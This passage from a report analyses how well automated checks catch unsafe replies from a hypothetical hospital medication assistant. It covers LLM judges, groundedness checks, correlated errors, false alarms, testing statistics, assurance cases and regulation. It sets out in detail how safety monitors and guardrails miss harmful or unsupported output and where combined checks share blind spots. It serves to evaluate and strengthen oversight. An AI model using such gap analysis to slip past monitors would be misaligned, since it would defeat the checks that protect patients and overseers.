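A judge can do well overall but worse on a subgroup. Guo and colleagues compared Jev and an LLM judge with human labels on 1,360 replies to harmful requests. Both had a kappa of 0.81 overall, but on the replies written by GPT-3.5, Jev's kappa was 0.67 and the LLM judge's was 0.79. Language can matter even more. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), researchers set a confidence threshold on English text so that Jev's answers above it would be 95% accurate. The answers reached that accuracy in only eight of 51 other locales. The hospital should calculate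 separate results for each language and for high-risk medicines such as apixaban, and label more replies for any group that has too few.

### Three judges and the same repairs

A developer with few labels might use several judges and trust what they agree on. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, August 2026) took this approach to compare three ways of repairing unsupported claims. The study took 916 RAGTruth answers that a trained detector had flagged, split them into claims, and tried each repair on every claim that seemed unsupported. One repair deleted the claim, one replaced it with a sentence from the source where possible, and one had a model rewrite it, falling back on the other two if the rewrite failed a check. Judges from three model families then checked the results for unsupported text.

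| Judge | Original flagged | After deletion | After replacement | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, but the measured size of the improvement differed widely between them. Deletion cut the share of answers flagged by Qwen by 39 percentage points and the share flagged by Gemma by four. Agreement between pairs of judges, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.07 to 0.48. Agreement with the human labels on the original answers was 0.32 for Qwen, 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma.

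The judges also passed few of the 176 answers that people had marked as clean: 26% for Qwen, 22% for Llama and 2% for Gemma. These figures probably make the judges look worse than they are. The detector had flagged all 176 answers, so they were unusually difficult cases, and given the gaps in RAGTruth's original labels, some of them probably weren't clean. Even so, Gemma flagged nearly everything, which would make it useless for deciding which replies to hold back.

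Deletion ranked first partly because it left less text to flag, about 64% of the original, compared with 80% after rewriting. Nobody measured whether the shortened answers were still useful, so a hospital can't choose a repair method based on these verdicts alone.

### After an update

The hospital has to repeat its tests whenever the judge changes, even if the new model is better overall. GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o on JudgeBench, but its bias toward one position on MT-Bench was 8.3 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for GPT-4o. An update can also change how harshly a judge scores, so the old threshold may no longer be suitable.

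The hospital should run the old and new judges on the same labelled replies before switching, and have pharmacists read the replies where the verdicts differ. The old judge may not be available later. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study.

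## What the error rates add up to in use

Suppose the hospital's assistant writes 10,000 replies a day, and 2% of them contain an unsupported claim like "ibuprofen is fine". The hospital runs a groundedness check with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, as in the earlier table of 1,000 replies.

Each day, the check flags 160 of the 200 bad replies and 5% of the 9,800 good ones, or 490. A pharmacist who reviews all 650 flagged replies will find a real problem in about 25% of them, which is the check's precision. The check misses the other 40 bad replies, and they reach patients.

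The check is still worth having. Among the replies that patients read, it cuts the share with an unsupported claim from one in 50 to about one in 230.

### When errors are rarer

In the earlier table, the same check had a precision of 64%, because 10% of those replies were bad. Precision depends on how common the problem is:

precision = recall × rate / (recall × rate + false positive rate × (1 − rate))

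| Share of replies that are bad | Caught per day | False alarms per day | Precision | Missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 200 |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% | 40 |
| 0.5% | 40 | 498 | 7% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% | 2 |

Improving the assistant therefore lowers the share of replies in the pharmacists' queue that are actually bad. If better search cut the share of bad replies overall to 0.5%, patients would be safer, but a pharmacist would have to read about 13 flagged replies to find one bad one.

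Psychologists call overlooking this effect the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) accounts for the effect by calculating precision as if 8% of requests were malicious, its estimate for real deployments. At that rate, the hospital's check would have a precision of 58%, but patients asking about their tablets are probably malicious much less often.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured the effect on software that looks for invented references in scientific papers, assuming that 2% of references are bad. About 16% of the references that Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged were bad, the highest precision of the independent checkers, but it caught only 48% of the bad references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% but also flagged 16% of the genuine ones, so its precision was about 10%. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 70% of the genuine references, so fewer than one in 35 of the references it flagged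 were bad.

They conclude that the false positive rate largely determines whether a checker is usable, since people have to review every flag. That makes sense for a conference with few reviewers. A hospital might reasonably accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer errors, because a missed error can injure someone, but it would have to pay people to review the extra flags.

### How false alarms accumulate

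An application usually runs several checks. Suppose the hospital has five, each of which wrongly stops 2% of harmless replies, independently of the others. A harmless reply passes all five with probability 0.98⁵ (about 90.4%), so together the checks stop 9.6% of harmless replies, or about 940 a day.

Each check may look acceptable to whoever set it up, so someone has to be responsible for the total. To keep the total at 2%, each of the five checks could wrongly stop only about 0.4% of requests.

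Stricter limits on false alarms make classifiers miss more harmful requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested pairs of safety classifiers, with each classifier set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests. One pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, together flagged 1.8% of harmless requests and missed 108 of 344 harmful ones. With thresholds adjusted to lower the pair's combined false-alarm rate to 1%, it missed 163.

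### Pressure on thresholds and reviewers

If a pharmacist needs two minutes for each flagged reply, 650 replies take almost 22 hours, or about three working days for one pharmacist. The pharmacist spends more than 16 of those hours on replies with nothing wrong.

The hospital will be tempted to raise the threshold. Suppose this cuts the false positive rate to 1% and recall to 60%. The check now flags 218 replies a day, more than half of them bad, and the pharmacists finish in about seven hours. But it misses 80 bad replies a day instead of 40. The pharmacists will notice the shorter queue straight away, but they won't see the extra 40 bad replies, because the check doesn't flag them.

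If the hospital keeps the lower threshold, its reviewers may stop paying attention. Hospitals already have this problem with software that warns doctors about drug interactions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of such warnings, with a median of 87%. At one academic medical centre, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can become a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss important ones.

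The form of an alert makes a large difference. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a study at one specialist hospital, mandatory alerts intercepted 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54% and reminders 1%. Part of the gap probably reflects the hospital's choice of which problems to put at each level. Even so, the result is a bad sign for labelling Edith Marlowe's ibuprofen sentence "not verified", because that label is closest to a reminder.

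### Adding a second check

The hospital could add a second groundedness check, also with 80% recall, and hold back a reply if either check flags it. If the two checks miss replies independently, the second catches 80% of the 40 that the first missed, which leaves 8. If both miss exactly the same replies, all 40 still pass.

Most real pairs fall somewhere between. The correlation between two checks' misses, φ, is 0 if they're independent and 1 if they always coincide. When each check misses a fraction m of the bad replies, the fraction that both miss is:

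m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

With m = 0.2 and 200 bad replies a day, that comes to 8 + 32φ.

The second check also adds false alarms. If it has a 5% false positive rate and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, the two together flag about 956 good replies a day instead of 490. If the hospital instead held back only the replies that both checks flag, false alarms would fall to about 25 a day under the same assumptions, but 72 bad replies would pass, more than with one check.

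### Different models, same mistakes

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even after the analysis accounted for which company made each model.

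The overlap was even larger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the others often outvoted it. A hospital could avoid this by holding back a reply if any of 15 judges objected, but it would then also hold back every reply that any judge flagged by mistake.

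Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a task much closer to groundedness checking. Nine models from seven families classified pairs of texts for entailment, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

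Kohli expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Choosing the best judge from each family didn't help, since those seven were worth only 1.9 votes. Kohli's sample included many items that people disagree on, so some shared errors may be defensible readings. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, though, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes.

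People also share errors, though apparently fewer than models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

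The most useful measurements for the hospital cover only misses. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) had three small open-weight models judge short factual claims without any source. When a number in the claim had been altered, all three models accepted it 3.1 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. When a name had been altered, they did so 18.1 times as often.

They also tested the judges on scientific claims, with and without the relevant text. The table applies the correlations they found to the hospital's two checks, keeping each check's recall at 80%.

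| What the judges received | Correlation of misses | Bad replies that would pass both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, for comparison | 0 | 8 |
| Claim and full abstract | 0.11 | 11 |
| Claim and the key sentences | 0.25 | 16 |
| Claim only | 0.32 | 18 |

The source text also helped each judge. The three judges unanimously accepted 10 of the 190 false claims without it and none with it. The hospital would therefore gain more from giving its judges the right leaflet than from adding judges that don't have it.

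However, the judges need the right text. When Zhou and Lin used a basic keyword search to find the evidence, the judges still rejected nearly all the false claims but accepted only about 30% of the true ones, half as many as before.

Some pairs of checks share no more misses than chance would produce. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, gpt-oss-safeguard and another monitor, Latent Guard, missed the same 190 of the 344 harmful requests, close to the 192 expected if their misses were independent. The hospital can measure the overlap for its own pair by running both checks on replies that pharmacists have already marked as bad.

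### From the flagged rate to the true rate

The hospital's dashboard shows that the check flagged 6.5% of the day's replies, which is more than three times the true share of bad replies. If the hospital knows the check's error rates, it can calculate the true share from the flagged share.

Specificity is the share of harmless items that a check passes, or one minus the false positive rate. Here it is 95%. Flags come from bad replies that the check catches and good replies that it wrongly flags:

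flagged = recall × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the rate gives:

flagged = (1 − specificity) + rate × (recall + specificity − 1)

Solving for the rate gives the correction:

rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the hospital, this is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 0.02, the 2% we started with.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and show how to calculate the uncertainty.

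Recall is hard to measure precisely because bad replies are rare. Suppose the pharmacists have found only 20 bad replies, and the check caught 16 of them. The measured recall is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The formula gives an estimate of 2.8% if recall is 58%, and 1.7% if it is 92%.

A small error in the false positive rate distorts the estimate more. If the true rate is 4% instead of 5%, the same dashboard reading implies that 3.3% of replies are bad. If it is 6%, the reading implies 0.7%. Most of the flags are false alarms, so the estimate depends heavily on how many the hospital subtracts.

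Suppose the hospital measured both error rates on the 1,000 labelled replies from the earlier table, 100 bad and 900 good. Lee and colleagues' method then gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to about 4% for the share of bad replies. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity. Labelling 10,000 good replies instead of 900 would narrow the interval to roughly 1% to 3%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction also becomes unstable when recall + specificity − 1 is small. This quantity is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one that flags at random. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, the quantity was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse.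 The hospital should therefore measure its check's error rates again whenever it changes the model that writes the replies.

### When the traffic changes

The correction still works if bad replies become more or less common, as long as recall and specificity stay the same. But both often change when the traffic does.

Suppose the hospital set its threshold using messages from adults, then opened the assistant to parents of sick children. Replies about children's doses involve more arithmetic, and the check might wrongly flag 10% of the good ones. It would flag 1,140 replies a day in total. If the hospital still used the old specificity in the formula, it would estimate that 8.5% of replies were bad, when the true share was still 2%.

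A fall in recall is more dangerous. If the check caught only 40% of the bad replies about children, it would flag 570 replies a day instead of 650, and the formula would give 0.9%. The dashboard would show an improvement while the number of bad replies reaching patients tripled from 40 to 120.

Changes this large are realistic. In *RAGScope*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a lightweight groundedness check on features such as how many of a reply's words appear in the source. On the kinds of data it had trained on, the check scored a random unfaithful answer above a random faithful one 88% of the time. On collections it hadn't trained on, the figure averaged 47%, slightly worse than chance. Training it instead on 100 labelled examples from the new collection raised this to 68%. Counting the reply's words that were missing from the source, which requires no training, reached 64%.

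A threshold can also fail because errors are much rarer in the new traffic than in the data used to set it. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of answers to scientific questions contained errors, but only 2.5% of answers to commonsense questions did. Thresholds chosen where errors were common had an F1 of only 0.06 on the commonsense questions.

Time alone can have a similar effect. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger found that GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine references to older papers and 76% of those to papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which it had probably never seen in training. A judge might likewise flag correct statements about a new medicine. Hosted models can also change while keeping the same name. Claude Opus 4.7's false positive rate on the same references was 7% in May 2026 and 15% in September.

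### Sampling the replies that passed

A dashboard based on flags can't show a fall in recall, so someone has to read replies that the check passed. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme case, an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but people who read the transcripts found 23 defects. The correction doesn't help in this case, because with no flags and the hospital's error rates it would put the share of bad replies at −7%.

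In 125 of 220 conversations, the model judge in that system wrote a note about a suspected bug. But the gate responded only to crashes and failed fixed tests, so the notes had no effect. Reading a few of the conversations that passed would have exposed the fault.

The hospital needs a larger sample because its misses are rarer. Among the 9,350 replies that pass each day, 40 are bad, or about 0.43%. A pharmacist who read 100 of the passed replies at random would have a 65% chance of finding no bad ones. The pharmacist would have to read about 700 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

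Suppose pharmacists read 1,000 passed replies over a month, about 33 a day, and find four bad ones. That suggests the check misses about 37 bad replies a day. It catches 160 a day, so its estimated recall is 160 / 197, or 81%. Because this estimate is based on only four misses, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 94%.

The pharmacists could find more misses by concentrating on replies that scored just below the threshold, but they should also read some of the others. In Liu and colleagues' tests, 14% of the answers in the half that the check rated safest were unfaithful. If the pharmacists read one in 10 of the borderline replies and one in 100 of the rest, they should count each error they find as 10 in the first group and 100 in the second.

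The pharmacists shouldn't see the check's verdicts, just as they shouldn't when they test a judge. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. Mixing some flagged replies in with the passed ones would keep the pharmacists from guessing the verdicts.

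Even careful readers overlook defects. When two people independently labelled 80 of the coffee agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine. Most of their disagreements were over real defects that one of them had overlooked. If only one pharmacist reads each sampled reply, the hospital should treat the number of misses found as a minimum.

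## What high-stakes assurance asks for, and why these checks fall short

With one groundedness check in place, the hospital's assistant still sends patients 40 replies a day that contain an unsupported claim. Suppose one in ten of those could injure someone, as "ibuprofen is fine" could injure Edith Marlowe. That makes four dangerous replies a day, or one in every 2,500 replies sent. The hospital has to decide whether it can accept that rate, and how sure it must be of the rate before patients rely on the assistant. Engineers who build aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems have established ways of making both decisions.

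### From hazards to an assurance case

Assurance is justified confidence, open to inspection by others, that a system has the properties its makers claim for it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe how engineers build up this confidence for conventional systems:

1. They identify the hazards, which are situations too likely to end in harm.
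2. They change the design to remove each hazard or limit its effects. If fire is a hazard, they can take away the fuel or add a system that puts fires out. That system can also fail, so they look for the new hazards it brings.
3. They write requirements for what the system must do to stay safe, along with their assumptions about its surroundings. Wrong assumptions are among the most common sources of trouble.
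4. They specify how the system will behave, and build it.
5. They verify that the specification meets the requirements, that the finished system meets the specification, and that anything extra in the system, such as the unused part of a software library, does no unacceptable harm.

They also keep the parts that prevent harm small and separate from the rest, because complexity causes faults.

An assurance case presents the result as a structured argument. It starts with a main claim, such as "this shutdown system will stop the reactor when needed", and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. Reviewers can then challenge any step. Bloomfield and Rushby say that other industries moved from codes of practice to assurance cases because they learned from painful experience that safety depends on the hazards of a particular system in a particular place. A good score on RAGTruth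 for a groundedness check would therefore be evidence for one small claim in the hospital's case.

### Trusting the model or trusting a guard

This process requires engineers to understand the critical parts almost completely. Nobody understands a large language model that well. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two ways to proceed, with many mixtures between them.

Under the trustworthiness view, engineers try to gain confidence in the AI itself by choosing its training data, testing it and restricting what it does. Under the dependability view, they trust the AI as little as possible and rely on a simple guard that they understand fully. For example, an AI system might fly a drone while a conventional navigation program checks that the drone is inside its permitted airspace and takes over if it leaves. The engineers then only have to show that the navigation program works.

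The hospital's checks serve as a guard, but most of them are language models or trained classifiers. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system "unassuredly guarded". A conventional program could find the word "ibuprofen" in a reply, but it would have trouble telling a recommendation from a warning. Self-driving cars have a similar problem. Conventional software can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit a pedestrian, but only if it has the pedestrian's location, which usually comes from a trained model.

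The 2024 report describes language models as having no model of the world, which fits newer models poorly. But its argument about assurance depends only on the premise that nobody can explain why a model's replies will be safe in every situation where it is used, and that is still true of much better models.

### How many replies would a test need?

Suppose the hospital wants to claim that at most one reply in 100,000 gives dangerous advice. At 10,000 replies a day, that would still allow about 36 dangerous replies a year.

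To test the claim, pharmacists review n randomly chosen replies and find nothing dangerous. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For the bound to reach one in 100,000, the pharmacists have to review 300,000 replies without finding a dangerous one. At two minutes each, that takes 10,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one pharmacist. If they find one dangerous reply, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and they need to review about 474,000 replies.

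The calculation also assumes that the pharmacists recognise every dangerous reply. If they overlook one in five, the bound is 3/(0.8n) and they need to review 375,000 replies. And the system has to stay the same while the sample is collected. A sample of 300,000 is a month of the hospital's traffic, so if the provider updated the model halfway through, the hospital would have half the evidence it needed about each version.

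### What aircraft makers know that the hospital doesn't

The standard for airliners is far stricter. Failures that prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must be so rare that nobody expects one in the whole working life of all aircraft of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby put this at about one failure per billion hours.

Nobody could show this by testing alone. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about 50%. One way to get this figure is to treat each hour as a trial and assume at the start that every failure rate is equally likely, which gives a chance of (n + 1)/(2n + 1). To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, engineers would therefore need to test the system for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still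 take more than a century.

Aircraft makers meet the standard because they know a great deal about the design before they test it. Suppose that identifying hazards, setting requirements and verifying the system leaves them 95% confident that it contains no dangerous faults. A system without such faults never fails dangerously, however long it runs, so the chance of no dangerous failures is already at least 95%. Tests then only have to address the remaining 5% chance that the system has dangerous faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, with this kind of prior confidence, n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely.

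The makers also don't have to justify the whole working life at once. In the first year, when few aircraft are flying, they might need confidence for only 100,000 hours, which takes 10,000 hours of testing. Experience from that year then helps to justify the second.

The hospital can't claim the same tenfold gain for its checks. That gain depends on the system having a good chance of being free of dangerous faults, but the hospital already knows that its check misses one bad reply in five.

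### An assurance case built on checks

Suppose the hospital tries to write an assurance case anyway. Without checks, 2% of the assistant's replies contain an unsupported claim and a tenth of those are dangerous, so one draft in 500 is dangerous. The hospital installs four checks, each with 80% recall, and makes this argument for its claim of at most one dangerous reply in 100,000:

1. A reply is dangerous if it makes a claim about medication that the hospital's documents don't support.
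2. The checks measure whether a reply makes such a claim.
3. Each check misses 20% of dangerous replies in use, as it did in testing.
4. The checks fail independently, so all four miss only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of dangerous replies.
5. Whenever a check fires, the patient is kept safe.

Patients would then receive one dangerous reply in about 312,500 (1/500 × 0.0016), about a third of the rate the claim allows. The arithmetic is correct, but every premise has a problem.

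**The hazard.** The definition leaves out dangerous replies that agree with the documents, such as one that matches an outdated leaflet or omits the warning about Marlowe's operation. It also leaves out harm from the checks. If each of the four checks wrongly flags 5% of good replies, independently of the others, together they hold back nearly one good reply in five. A patient who gets no answer about a missed apixaban tablet might skip it, which makes a clot more likely. Like the system that puts out fires, the checks also create hazards, and the hospital has to include those hazards in its case.

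A groundedness score that averages over claims can be higher for the ibuprofen reply than for the safe one, even when the software calculates both scores correctly. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the finished system would meet a specification that doesn't meet the requirement.

The hospital measured recall on 100 replies with unsupported claims of every kind, but only about ten would be dangerous. If a check caught eight of the ten, its true recall on dangerous replies could plausibly be from 49% to 94%. At 49%, four independent checks would let through about one dangerous reply for every 7,400 replies of all kinds. Recall can also fall when patients start asking about different medicines.

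**Independence.** Models tend to share mistakes, and Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to show that two systems fail independently. Suppose one in 200 of the hospital's dangerous replies gets past all four checks, perhaps because the search gave each check the same misleading passage. Those replies alone would reach patients at a rate of one in 100,000 (1/500 × 1/200), which is the whole allowance. By the 3/n rule, the hospital would need 600 dangerous replies, each caught by at least one check, to show that shared failures are rarer than that. To find 600 naturally occurring ones, pharmacists would have to read about 300,000 replies, as many as for a direct test of the main claim. They could write dangerous replies themselves, but deliberately written errors can differ from a model's own.

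If pharmacists correctly handled 99% of the dangerous replies that the checks flagged, the other 1% would still reach patients at a rate of about one in 50,000, twice the limit. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two accidents in which correct information didn't lead to safe action. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never correctly predicted her path. In 1989, an engine failed on a British Midland flight and the pilots shut down the working one, although several instruments correctly showed which was damaged. The crash killed 47 people. A pharmacist with hundreds of flags to read could also overlook a correct one.

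All these problems arise with ordinary patients, so the case fails whether or not Vassilev is right that attackers can always get past a filter.

### What credit the checks deserve

A developer could reply that one in 100,000 is the wrong standard. Without the assistant, Marlowe might wait on the phone for a pharmacist or take the ibuprofen in her cupboard. Pharmacists make mistakes too. If they gave dangerous advice in one call out of 1,000 (an invented figure), the hospital would need to review 3,000 replies correctly and find none dangerous to show that the assistant was no worse. That would take about 100 hours, which a hospital could manage.

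Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that many AI applications need only modest confidence, because they don't pose an immediate and frequent threat to life. Testing might be enough for these applications, especially together with other reasons for confidence, such as varied checks. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest comparing an AI system with people to estimate what failure rate is tolerable.

But the public may expect more from a machine than from a person. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, who thought that even 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster, although Germany had about 3,200 road deaths a year. A pharmacist's mistake also usually affects only one patient, while a model that wrongly treats ibuprofen as safe may repeat the advice to everyone who asks. But once the hospital finds the model's mistake, it can correct it for all patients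 at once.

Another argument for checks is that they improve quickly and that developers can add or replace them without rebuilding the application. These changes should reduce harm, but they also make strong claims harder to support, because tests of the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. The hospital could review 3,000 replies after every major update, but not 300,000.

The checks can therefore support a modest claim, such as "they stop most unsupported advice of the kinds we tested". Such a claim can help in a larger assurance case, as a similar one does for nuclear plants. A plant typically has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and a shutdown system that engineers have assured to a high standard. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, but the limitation system still gets some credit because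 it makes emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive, less frequent.

The hospital's checks could do the same job as the limitation system. The assistant drafts 20 dangerous replies a day, and if one check stops 16 of them, a guard behind it would have to handle the other four. That guard could be fairly crude, perhaps sending the patient to a pharmacist each time, without annoying many people. But the hospital doesn't yet have a guard that could do the shutdown system's job.

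### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, but European law sets no maximum error rate for an assistant like this. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the provider's instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which the provider may achieve with backup or fail-safe plans. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

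These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set two dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

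A system already on the market by its compliance date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of these standards, on how providers manage quality, had appeared by then. The rest were still in development.

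The hospital's assistant would be high-risk under the EU AI Act's product route if it counted as a medical device and needed an outside body to assess it. The Act's requirements would then apply on top of the existing medical device rules (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*).

A check might also count as a safety component of such a device. Under the Digital Omnibus, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, but not if it is meant only for purposes such as user assistance or convenience. So a vendor that sells a check to prevent dangerous medication advice may take on duties that a vendor selling a similar check to improve customer service doesn't. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list false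 negatives and false positives among the malfunctions that can make a component relevant to safety. The draft dates from May, before the Omnibus changed the definition of a safety component, so the final version may differ.

EU law mentions guardrails by name in one area. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, including systems that foreseeably do so and lack adequate safeguards. The Omnibus lists prompt guardrails and content filters among the possible safeguards, but they must demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it, so installing a filter is not enough by itself.

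### Guidance from NIST and Singapore

Official guidance on testing is voluntary and leaves each organisation to set its own acceptable error rate. In the United States, NIST invited comments until March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sets out draft practices for testing language models with benchmarks and acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Another NIST publication, from February, shows how to estimate the uncertainty in benchmark scores using statistical models, with results from 22 language models.

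In August, NIST published another draft, which describes a four-stage method for designing an evaluation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that the method helps organisations build their own tests instead of all relying on the same one. The hospital could use it to plan a test of medication advice, but would still have to decide what result was good enough.

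NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published advice on evaluation in July. The advice doesn't cover adversarial testing of safeguards or how to interpret results, so it wouldn't help the hospital with either.

In January 2026, Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, published the most detailed guidance for an application like the hospital's. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* covers five risks: inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and adversarial prompts. It tells developers to choose the relevant risks, set thresholds, run the tests and then decide whether the application has passed.

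The kit recommends testing the whole application first, as a patient would use it, and then its components, such as the search and the input and output filters. The hospital needs both kinds of test. Testing only the groundedness check wouldn't reveal that the application fails to act on the check's flags, and testing only the whole application might reveal a dangerous reply without showing which part had failed.

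IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because a medical diagnosis tool needs more accuracy than a general enquiry service. It concludes that "each organisation must determine its own safety threshold". That is reasonable for a guide that covers every industry, but a hospital could follow the kit carefully, set a lenient threshold and report that its assistant had passed. Readers of that result need to know the threshold and why the hospital chose it.

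### The argument from legal risk

Lawyers and privacy staff have a different reason to look beyond checks. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue that a company relying only on guardrails exposes itself to significant liability. They make this argument in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, an opinion piece published by the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals.

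They accept that guardrails are easy to install and good at catching obvious problems, such as threats or hate speech, but argue that legal trouble more often comes from context. A reply can give plausible but wrong medical advice, or treat a protected group unfairly, without containing a banned word. The ibuprofen sentence is a good example, and the Air Canada ruling shows that a company can be liable for a polite, plausible answer that is wrong.

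All three work for Luminos.AI, which sells software for managing AI's legal risks, so they have a commercial interest in persuading companies that guardrails aren't enough. They give no measurements and concentrate on simple filters. They dismiss groundedness checks in one sentence as technically limited, but a hospital with a good one and the right leaflets would catch some of the errors they describe.

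Their practical advice is better than their evidence. They suggest that governance teams ask which risks the guardrails don't cover, how consistent the guardrails are, what evidence shows that they work, and what happens when they fail. They also recommend testing both ordinary use and attacks, because most of an application's users, like Marlowe asking what to take for her shoulder, aren't trying to break it.

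## Controls that give stronger guarantees

The checks described so far look for errors in text that has already been sent or written. The hospital can get stronger guarantees by limiting what the model can write or do, so that some errors can't happen.

### Restricting the model

| Restriction | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output format | Every output has the permitted fields and values | Software rejects anything else | The values can be false |
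| Replies chosen from approved text | A pharmacist approved every sentence the patient reads | Nothing else the model writes reaches the screen | The model can choose the wrong text, or the text can be out of date |
| Calculation by ordinary code | The result follows from the inputs | The code is correct | The inputs or the formula can be wrong for this patient |
| Access rights | The model can't disclose records it never received or take actions it has no permission for | A program outside the model enforces the rights on every path | The model can misuse whatever it can reach |

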